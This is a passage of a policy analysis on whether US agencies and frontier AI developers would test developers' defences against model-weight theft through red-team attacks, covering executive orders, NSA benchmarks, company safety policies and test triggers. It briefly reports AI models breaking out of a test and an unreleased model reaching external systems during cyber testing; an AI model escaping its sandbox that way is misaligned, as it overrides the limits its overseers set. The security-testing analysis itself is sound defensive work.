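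Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. His administration's later AI Action Plan said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025)). None of the later documents covered here restored developers' duty to report on how they protect model weights.

### The 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, addressed espionage more directly. It warned that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI work, and that rivals had used research collaborations, investments, insiders and advanced hacking to gain access to US science.

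The memorandum gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and other agencies 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the "most plausible avenues" by which foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to take all appropriate and lawful steps to reduce the risks. Their list would have resembled RAND's list of 38 routes to a company's weights, but with classified information behind it, and it would have been a good starting point for planning an attack test. The memorandum did not ask for such a test, though an official who read that instruction broadly might have treated one that a company had agreed to as an appropriate step.

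It was much more specific about testing models. The AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. The institute would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers. The Energy Department had to develop tests of what information models could provide about nuclear and radiological weapons, with an interface for "human-led red-teaming".

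The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop the ability to run "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' "capacity to detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The aim was to find out how much a misused model could speed up hacking. The NSA is the agency best equipped to imitate a foreign state's attack on a developer, but its explicit assignment was to test models rather than developers' security.

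### The Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers so that companies can "actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and insiders.

In its comments on the planned document, METR suggested that the government test the security of companies that request it, using attacks as capable as a nation-state's. The published recommendation is broad enough to allow such tests but does not mention them. An agency could also follow it by briefing a company's recruiters on foreign spies.

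The plan sets a much higher standard for the data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies. These must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly RAND's SL5. The plan recommends new technical standards for them, but does not recommend attacking a finished data centre to test whether the standards work. It also recommends keeping equipment from foreign adversaries out of American AI infrastructure. Neither recommendation would show how well a developer protects the models it trains in its own data centres.

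The plan also recommends a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". This comes closer to inviting an attack, and some of the vulnerabilities might be in the ordinary software around a model, but the contestants would not be trying to get past a developer's guards or deceive its staff.

### How the 2026 framework works

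Trump signed his main order on the subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its testing programme assesses whether models can hack.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare models. The tasks in this one are secret, but they might include finding an unknown flaw in a program or breaking into a practice network. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model".

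A developer that has almost finished a new model can ask the government whether the model is above the threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government can choose these partners to get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A water company, for example, might use it to find and repair flaws in its software. Because the government goes first, its access could begin well over a month before the public release.

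A developer can refuse to take part. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the NSA's director can designate a model but cannot use this process to block its release. But Breaking Defense (2026) reported that there was "no opting-out" of the NSA's assessment. That is probably right for models already on sale, since the NSA could test them as a customer, but it would need the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

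A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline, according to Stanciuc. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August, and those at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). But the White House does not plan to publish it. Forlini reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that only a select group of companies will know the details.

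Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Several parts of the administration will take part in the reviews, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. During a review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used them.

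The order attaches its confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements to the government's access, so they seem intended to protect a model while officials examine it rather than to check the developer's security. They would not necessarily change how the developer stores its own copy. If the government receives the weights instead of using the model remotely, the review also creates a second copy that a spy could steal.

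### Why a hacking score says little about theft

The benchmark measures how useful a model would be to a hacker. It does not test the company's network, buildings or staff, which determine whether a hacker could steal the model.

Suppose two developers each have a model that completes 70 of 100 hacking tasks. The first keeps its weights behind a restricted interface, and a capable spy service has a 5 percent chance of stealing them in a year. The second lets hundreds of employees copy the weights, and the same service has a 50 percent chance. The NSA would give both models the same score, even though the second is ten times as likely to be stolen.

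The score still helps estimate how much harm a theft would do. A state that stole a high-scoring model would gain a powerful hacking tool, so it makes sense to protect such models first. But hacking is only one reason to steal a model. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research could fall below the NSA's threshold and still be very valuable to a rival developer.

A model that is good at hacking might also threaten its developer's own security by attacking the company from inside or breaking out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A high score for hacking ability would be a good reason for a company to strengthen the barriers around a model, but someone would still have to test whether those barriers worked.

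The order does ask agencies to look for flaws in software generally. It created a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and willing companies coordinate how they find vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. This could remove some flaws that a spy would use against a developer, and it might give a red team somewhere to report a zero-day after using it. But it would do little about engineers who could be bribed or careless rules about who can copy the weights.

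### The memorandum that leaves room for an attack

Trump also signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, in June 2026. It replaced Biden's NSM-25 and contains the wording that comes closest to calling for a test of developers. The White House told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, or by early October. The partnerships are meant "to help secure America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" and may include "joint AI red-team exercises".

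The memorandum does not define a red-team exercise. If the term means what AI red-teaming meant in the 2023 order, agencies and companies would look for flaws in models. But the stated purpose is to secure the technology, and the memorandum defines AI security as protection across the whole "AI technology stack", including servers, data-centre storage and cloud services. By that definition, an exercise could be an attempt to break into a company's training cluster.

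The exercises could also be much smaller. The memorandum mentions protection from distillation, so NSA staff might pose as customers and send a model thousands of questions to see whether the company noticed. That would be a developer test, because it would examine the company's monitoring, but it would require none of the skills needed to break into a building or recruit a spy. The word "joint" suggests that company staff would help run the exercises, so the people guarding the network might know when an attack was coming.

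The agencies must seek partnerships, but companies can decline them, and a partnership need not include a red-team exercise. It might instead consist of threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint research, better protection for data centres, or technical support like that given to defence contractors. The work also depends on funding from Congress.

Even so, NSPM-11 is a better basis for a voluntary developer test than the law passed in December 2025. That law lets the NSA collaborate with companies while it writes guidance, but partnerships under the memorandum to secure the technology could continue after the guidance was finished. The memorandum also at least mentions red-teaming.

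The memorandum also asks the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security. These must include ways to verify that high-security AI systems meet their requirements, which could involve attacking the systems. The methods would probably matter to a developer mainly when it ran such a system for an agency.

| Document | Developer test | Model test | What it asks about developers' security |
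|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | No | Companies had to report results | Companies had to report how they protected training and weights |
| NSM-25, October 2024 (replaced June 2026) | No | Agencies had to offer or develop tests | Agencies had to list likely foreign attacks on the supply chain |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | Recommended | Agencies should help developers protect their work |
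| Executive order, June 2026 | No | Agencies must develop a benchmark; companies may submit unreleased models | No report or inspection |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Allowed if "red-team exercises" include break-ins | Also allowed | Agencies must offer partnerships to willing companies |

### What the NSA has disclosed about its work

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, this could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy in a government facility, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. None of these would let the NSA attack a developer's systems. An account on a company's chatbot, for example, doesn't give an agency permission to search the company's servers.

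Kosiba's remarks also did not show that the framework was fully running. He did not identify the companies in the discussions or the models the NSA was using.

The NSA does seem to be testing defences with AI, but on US military networks. Defense One relayed a New York Times report that the agency was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos for these tests and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Some of this experience would be useful in testing an AI company. The NSA could use the same model to look for a way into a consenting developer's network, and compare the model's progress with that of a human team.

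The NSA's description of its AI Security Center is also unclear about attack tests. The center's web page is now titled NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. It describes work to counter vulnerabilities, form partnerships and promote good security practices, to protect AI used in national security systems and by defence contractors. The NSA promises "a hacker mindset" and defines its task as protecting training data and models from attack, theft and damage. The page does not offer to carry out test attacks on companies, though a red team could have the same aims.

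The NSA's December 2026 statement is similarly vague. It warned that foreign spies were targeting the labs' models, research and people. According to Lotz, it described a collaboration to "collectively defend" against the threat so that companies could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". It did not explain what the NSA does for the companies.

The statement also appeared to respond to stories that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report. The possible rules included requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive AI-driven work, limiting customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and giving the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking results. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and did not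 immediately respond to a request for further comment.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has carried out a test attack on a frontier developer. It may have done so anyway, since both the agency and the company might want to keep a test secret. But a company that had done well would have a strong reason to ask permission to mention it. A good result would have given Anthropic a strong answer to the December *Financial Times* story about its defences.

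### Whether to add developer tests to the framework

The best argument for adding developer tests to the 2026 framework is that officials and companies already have a process for discussing unreleased models, and the June order requires protection for companies' secrets. Brianna Rosen, a research director at IAPS, said the order began to create the institutions that more capable AI would require, and welcomed its closer coordination between government and industry. Developer tests would need much the same cooperation. The NSA would also know which models would be most dangerous if stolen, which could help it decide whose defences to test first.

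The framework's timing is a serious problem, however. A 30-day review is far shorter than a typical OC4 operation, which takes a year. Officials also prefer models that are nearly ready for release, so a test attached to the review would begin after the weights had spent weeks or months on the developer's servers. According to the Cipher Brief piece, internal models, including those that companies use for AI research, are especially valuable targets. A company that never planned to release such a model would have little reason to submit it for review, so the test could miss the model that most needed protection.

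Excluding open models would leave another gap. Nobody needs to steal weights that a company has published, but the company may still have unpublished models and valuable know-how. A state could also tamper with an open model during training, hoping that thousands of businesses would install it. A developer test should cover such a company even if the framework does not cover its models.

Trust is another reason to keep the tests separate. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, pointed out that the final decision on a model belongs to the head of an intelligence agency, not to a civilian body such as NIST. If the NSA also ran test attacks on developers, a company might worry that a poor result would affect how the agency treated its models, or that testers looking for weights would come across its cryptography research. It could then leave the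 whole voluntary programme, and the government would lose the model tests as well.

Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon show how easily other disputes could interfere with this kind of testing. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a separate dispute over export controls. The NSA kept working with Anthropic's models through special exceptions, but it is much easier for the government to keep buying a company's product during a lawsuit than to persuade the company to let it break into its network.

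A combined programme could also mislead the public. If a developer announced that the NSA had tested its latest model, customers might assume that the company was secure, when the agency had only measured how well the model could hack. With both the framework and the benchmark secret, customers could not easily find out what had been tested.

On balance, the partnerships under NSPM-11 would suit developer tests better. The NSA could still use the framework's contacts and its knowledge of which models are most dangerous, but it could spend a year on an attack and include models that a company never meant to release. A developer could also refuse the attack and continue to submit its models for review. However, the arrangement would depend on a presidential memorandum, which might not last. NSM-25 lasted less than 20 months, barely enough time to plan a year-long attack, carry it out and check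 the repairs.

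## What should make a test due: capability thresholds and other triggers

A partnership under NSPM-11 could permit a red-team attack on a developer without settling when it should take place. Someone also has to choose a trigger, the condition that makes a test due. The trigger affects whether the test happens while there is still time to protect a model or after someone may already have copied it.

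### Five kinds of trigger

A capability trigger makes a test due once a model can do something specified in advance, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided, or once its developer can no longer rule this out. None of the proposals for government red teams defines such a trigger precisely. Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for the NSA to test developers approaching AGI comes closest, but he doesn't specify how close they must be. Companies' own safety policies are more exact. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published policies and measures to protect model weights in eleven. But crossing a threshold in these policies mostly requires the company to improve its defences, not to let outsiders test them by attacking.

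Under government designation, a test comes due when officials put a particular model, system or company on a list. Nevo relies on this for "strategically important" AI systems but doesn't define the phrase, and the essay supports at least two readings. Part of it is about the economy's growing dependence on AI, which suggests that a widely used coding assistant would qualify even if its abilities were ordinary. Elsewhere Nevo writes about capabilities that matter to national security, so an unreleased model that nobody outside the company has used could also qualify. The NSA already designates "covered frontier models" under the June 2026 order, but only for hacking ability and only for model tests. A clear advantage of designation is that officials can act on secret intelligence, such as a report that a foreign service has begun recruiting at a particular company.

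The third kind of trigger depends on the company's status. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that, from the programme's third year, their exercises could become compulsory for companies that hold a large enough federal contract or that the government classes as critical infrastructure. They don't specify the contract's size beyond "some dollar-value threshold" or say who would decide which developers are critical infrastructure.

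The dollar figure would be hard to set because contract values can change quickly. Banerjee and Aarne counted 254 Defense Department AI contracts worth up to $269 million in total in August 2022, and 657 worth up to $4.3 billion a year later. The average potential value rose from about $1.1 million to about $6.5 million. A $5 million threshold would have been far above the average in the first year and below it in the second, though most of the contractors were probably not frontier developers.

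A government contract is a convenient trigger because the government can attach conditions to money it is already offering. It also suits the danger that most concerns Banerjee and Aarne, that a foreign state will corrupt a model, because the state gains more if many agencies use that model. A contract is less suitable as a trigger for testing defenses against theft, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth stealing whether or not its developer sells to the government. A developer that disliked the test could also turn the contract down.

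A calendar trigger makes a test due at a fixed interval, regardless of what the company has built. RAND's yearly in-house review at SL1 is an example. Nevo's exercises combine a calendar with a designation, because officials would choose the systems and the attacks would then recur every three months. Banerjee and Aarne call their exercises "periodic" but give no period. A calendar trigger doesn't require anyone to measure a model, so a company can't postpone the test by disputing the measurement. But defenders would know when to be alert, as in Miyazono's pilot.

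Finally, a test could become due after a security incident, such as a theft, a break-in or a near miss. Neither Nevo nor Banerjee and Aarne include this trigger, although a real intrusion is good evidence that someone wants what the company has. One possible definition comes from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for regulation, whose "critical safety incidents" include the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights and malicious changes to them. That wording would not cover an attempted theft that the company stopped at the last moment, so a test trigger would also need to include near misses.

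Incidents already lead companies to change their security. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Requiring a test after an incident would add an outside check on whether such changes worked. The main drawbacks are that the test would come late and that companies would have a reason not to look too hard for intruders.

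### What Anthropic promises now, and what it promised before

Anthropic grades its own protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale separate from RAND's despite the similar numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) sets out the company's plans for each capability threshold and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

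A model reaches the lowest threshold if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to such models and promises to maintain or improve them. A model reaches the next threshold if it could replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. For such models, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

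A model crosses another threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The industry recommendation is again roughly SL4. Anthropic's own commitments include pursuing ambitious experimental security projects, keeping central records of all critical AI development, and using AI to search those records for signs of theft or misconduct.

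The policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so it would not require stronger security just because a model was exceptional at hacking.

Anthropic also makes the choice of attacker depend on who has joined a credible industry-wide safety regime. It recommends security that can stop the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, while members would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If a foreign state joined, a red team would no longer need to imitate its spies. That would require a great deal of trust in a rival with much to gain from cheating. For now, Anthropic's August risk report puts states that use novel chains of zero-days outside the scope of its safeguards.

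Anthropic's policy does not promise any outside attack on the company's defences. It presents red-teaming and bug bounties as ways to find jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Outside reviewers will examine some of the company's risk reports, but the policy requires them to have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities. About once a year, another outsider checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

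Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) includes a goal called "world-class internal red-teaming." Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal with an automated system that attacks the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempts in all 24 comparisons. This was a model test, so it provides no evidence about whether a spy could reach the weights. The public roadmap omits some details of Anthropic's security to avoid helping attackers, so the company may have unpublished plans for attack tests.

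Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more specific. It applied the ASL-3 security standard once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, or could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic expected, but did not promise, that its audits at that level would include "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by renowned expert red-teamers. This is the clearest published link between a model's abilities and outside red-team testing of its developer.

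The same policy required ASL-3 to stop attackers including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and states running broad campaigns against many targets at once. It excluded states that targeted Anthropic in particular and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these excluded attackers much more dangerous. From May 2025 the policy also excluded employees who could access the systems that handle weights, a group that would include a well-placed spy.

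The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also still includes some non-binding plans from October 2024. Anthropic intended to work with a range of outside red teams, simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers, and test its physical security. These plans resemble RAND's requirements for SL3 more than they resemble a state-grade test.

A tougher standard, ASL-4, was meant to protect model weights from states. The 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, but Anthropic never detailed the standard in that policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain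 circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two main thresholds. A High model significantly increases existing dangers, and a Critical model could create a new kind of severe danger. According to the extracts that METR published, a High model needs "appropriate security controls" during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it.

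Applying the rules before release is sensible, since a model can be stolen before it launches. But the thresholds describe the model and don't specify an attacker, so a red team wouldn't know from them whether to imitate a gang or a foreign intelligence service. Nevo complained in 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

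OpenAI has since had to act on its highest cyber threshold, Critical. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra.

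OpenAI responded by adding encryption, monitoring and stronger protection for weights, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. It also said it had increased "robustness testing of our safeguards and security controls". That could include attacks on the company's own systems, but OpenAI did not say who was testing them or how strong any attacks were. The government agencies and safety organisations it planned to involve would test Astra's capabilities rather than the company's security. eWeek reports that OpenAI is preparing a new version of the framework, which could be more specific.

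Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", each of which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR reviewed in December 2025, groups them under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Nevo found that under version 2.0, DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A company that followed RAND's SL2 benchmark in full would get an outside penetration test, but one much weaker than a state's attack.

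| Policy | Capability | Security | Attackers it should stop | Outside attack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Most attackers, but not states using novel chains of zero-days | Not promised |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Novel weapons, or automated research | About SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Strongest plausible attackers outside a safety regime | Not promised |
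| Anthropic, 2025 | Help with weapons of mass destruction, or automation of a junior researcher's work | ASL-3 standard | Criminals, some insiders and untargeted state campaigns | Expected, by expert red-teamers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High | "Appropriate security controls" during development | Not specified by the threshold | Not specified by the threshold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical | Safeguards during development, even without a planned release | Not specified by the threshold | Increased testing for Astra, by unnamed testers |
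| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Substantial help in causing mass casualties | SL2 | Professional opportunists | A penetration test, if it follows RAND's benchmark in full |

For models with similar weapons-related abilities, Anthropic aimed in 2025 to stop organised criminals, while DeepMind aimed only to stop individual professionals. If each company tested itself against the attackers it aimed to stop, Anthropic would face a much stronger attack, so passing would not mean the same thing at both companies.

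### Who decides that a model is covered

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard applies to what Thiergart and colleagues call "covered models", which are frontier models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection". So the developer sets the thresholds, measures the model and decides whether it qualifies. The draft doesn't list the capabilities that should count, though Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use for SL5 is at a company approaching fully automated AI research.

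Thiergart and colleagues disagree with Anthropic, which recommends roughly SL4 for that capability. A red team testing for SL5 would have to imitate an operation about ten times larger than at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues have the better argument if a state would make stealing such a model one of its top priorities, which seems likely because the state could use the model to build better ones. Anthropic itself wrote in 2025 that it might need something stronger than ASL-4 for a model that dramatically accelerated progress.

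Developers have a reason to set the capability threshold high, because the security requirements for models above it are burdensome. The weights of such a model would have to stay in isolated enclaves, each within a single building, and only code that the company had tested and signed could run there. Larger transfers between enclaves would require encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. A company that wanted to keep training across sites could decide that its latest model fell short of the threshold.

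Having an outside body set the threshold would reduce this temptation. But designation under the draft leads only to stronger defences, so another rule would have to require an attack test for covered models.

### European and Californian thresholds

Some public rules now require developers to set capability thresholds. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. According to METR's extract, Measure 4.1 of the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk "in terms of model capabilities" for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The measure does not itself require a security test when a model moves up a tier. The unreached tier could still be useful, because it gives a company and its testers a defined danger to prepare for.

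California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. This provision lets developers set the thresholds themselves and doesn't require a red-team attack when a model crosses one.

California's law says that a large developer must write, implement and "comply with" its framework. If a company wrote in its framework that a state-grade team would attack it before it trained a model with certain abilities, that voluntary promise could become a legal duty without new legislation. The company's lawyers might see this as a reason not to make the promise.

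OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and a separate chapter on managing security risks. It has no separate tier for AI self-improvement, although the Preparedness Framework tracks that risk and Thiergart and colleagues give it as their main reason for SL5.

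Laws can also use a company's spending as a trigger. In its proposals for regulation, Anthropic refers to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and suggests that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A spending rule is crude, but it would cover a developer before it trains a dangerous model, which a capability rule can do only if someone forecasts the capability.

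### One model, five dates

Suppose a developer finishes the main training of a model in January. In March, staff find the model has crossed a cyber capability threshold. The developer wins a large federal contract in June and releases the model in September. Suppose also that a foreign intelligence service copied the weights in February, and the developer discovers this in November.

| Trigger | When the test is due | Time since the weights existed |
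|---|---|---|
| Capability | March, when staff measure the model | 2 months |
| Calendar, with exercises each January, April, July and October | April | 3 months |
| Federal contract | June, if the contract is large enough and the programme is in its third year | 5 months |
| Government designation | August, if officials wait for the review before release | 7 months |
| Security incident | November | 10 months |

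All of these tests come after the theft. The designation date is the least certain, because Nevo's "strategically important" could apply to this model in March, in September or never. None of the five triggers makes a test due at public release. By September the weights have already been on the company's servers for eight months, so the release matters less for theft than it might seem.

Only the scheduled exercise in early January, before the model was complete, could have helped, because the company would have stored the new weights behind much the same defences as the old ones. But Nevo's exercises would have taken place that January only if officials had already designated one of the company's earlier systems.

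Triggers based on capability come late because a model must exist before anyone can measure what it can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy reduced the delay by requiring staff to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless they could show that it hadn't. OpenAI took the same approach with Astra, but still introduced the stricter controls only after the model existed. There is no public sign that anyone stole Astra, but a thief who got in a week before those controls would have faced weaker defences. Anthropic's policy also provided for deleting weights that the company could not protect, but deletion would not affect a copy that had already been stolen.

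The company would also need time to fix the weaknesses a test found. A test that began in March and lasted a year, like a typical OC4 operation, would end six months after the release. If the repairs took as long as Harris and Harris's expert expected for SL4 measures (18 to 24 months), the company would finish them between two and two and a half years after the release. Even with a three-month test, the repairs would last until at least December of the following year. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times, so the test would mainly protect later models.

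Judging by the companies' own timetables, the same thing could happen with automated research. Anthropic's roadmap says it is plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but the target date for its broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks, which the SL5 draft requires, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, though without equally strong physical protection, and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

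The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Its goal of letting companies switch to SL5 within months assumes that they have already done the slow work on buildings and chips. If a model crossed the research threshold in early 2027, a red team could tell the developer what was wrong, but fixing it might take a year or more.

As a partial remedy, Nevo proposes using small government pilot facilities as "emergency" homes for models that turn out, after training, to need exceptional protection. Moving a model there would be faster than rebuilding a company's own data centre. But the pilots would support only running models, not the main stage of training, so the developer's researchers would still need somewhere else to build the next model.

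### Testing before the threshold

The obvious solution is to test earlier, when a developer expects its next models to cross a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had such an early warning. The company aimed to meet ASL-3 security, or come close, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A similar rule could make an attack test due at the warning stage, while the company still had time to fix any weaknesses.

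This works only if people can predict capabilities reasonably well. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that they often can. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within a year or so. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93 percent for Mythos. Meserole argued that models' ability to find software flaws had also followed a visible trend for nearly two years, so the latest models should not have surprised anyone.

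But a benchmark score is easier to predict than a threshold described in words. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated research threshold in April and July 2026, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, it had said that ruling out an earlier research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. Testers could use a forecast to decide roughly when to start, but it would be a poor basis for a precise deadline.

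The main objection to early triggers is that they would occupy scarce testers with models that aren't worth stealing. Suppose five developers each begin four large training runs a year, and one run in four produces a model that crosses a threshold. Testing before every run would take 20 operations a year, 15 of them for models that never cross it. If these were OC4 operations, they could take up to a fifth of the 100 or more that RAND thinks a top cyber power can mount each year. When Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks from ASL-3, it made the related argument that protecting a model from states is a low priority if the model would not make a state much more dangerous.

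This is a good argument against testing before every training run, but a much weaker one against testing each company early. A company's models share its buildings, staff and much of its network, so one thorough test can help protect several of them. Five developers would need five tests a year instead of 20, or fewer if each were tested only when forecast to reach a capability threshold within two years. Commercial teams could look for ordinary weaknesses before then.

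An early test would miss whatever the company changed afterwards, such as a new data centre or a different system for controlling access to weights. A smaller test of those changes, due when a model crossed the threshold, would catch much of what the early test missed. The forecast is harder to get right, because the developer knows most about its next model and has a reason to predict a later crossing if it doesn't want the test. Someone else would have to check the forecast, which would require access to the company's unreleased models and training plans.

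## How a company would agree to be attacked, and under what rules

Whatever triggers a test, the red team needs permission before it starts, because breaking into a company's computers without permission is a crime. The company can volunteer for the test, accept it as a condition of a federal contract, or be required by law to undergo it.

A company that volunteers to be attacked has the most say over the rules. METR's idea of testing companies on request works this way, and so do the partnerships with "willing" companies under NSPM-11. But a volunteer can leave its weakest system off the list of targets, or withdraw when the test starts to go badly.

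A federal contract gives the government more bargaining power, but it might cover only the systems that serve the government. A developer could run its model for the Pentagon in a separate, well-guarded data centre and let the testers attack that, while its researchers kept the next model's weights on the company's research network. An agency that wanted the research network tested would have to name it in the contract.

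A law could apply to every developer, including those that sell nothing to the government. It would have to be a new law, because no bill or order so far clearly lets intelligence or military agencies attack an American firm without its consent. Even then, the testers would need the company's help, at least to confirm that they are authorized if a guard stops them.

### From volunteers to compulsion in three years

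Banerjee and Aarne propose a pilot in which one or two major AI companies would volunteer while the organisers worked out basic procedures, found practical problems and built trust with developers. Two or three more companies could volunteer in the second year. By the third, the exercises could become mandatory for large federal contractors and designated critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne think this schedule would give companies enough time to strengthen their security.

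If every company accepted, three to five would have taken part by the end of the second year. Banerjee and Aarne name five frontier developers elsewhere in *AI Integrity* (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), so at most two might need to be compelled to take a first test. Compulsion would matter more for repeat tests, since a company that did badly might not volunteer again. Banerjee and Aarne don't say who would judge whether the pilot had succeeded, or what legal power would bind a company that had no federal contract.

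Nevo does not say whether a company could refuse the quarterly exercises. The essay's phrase "required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily" refers only to the adoption of new security tools. Making repairs mandatory suggests some compulsion, though a company could volunteer for the attack and agree in advance to fix what it revealed. Nevo also gives no rules of engagement. That is understandable in a two-sentence proposal, but physical break-ins and zero-days are the methods that most need such rules.

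### What the written rules have to settle

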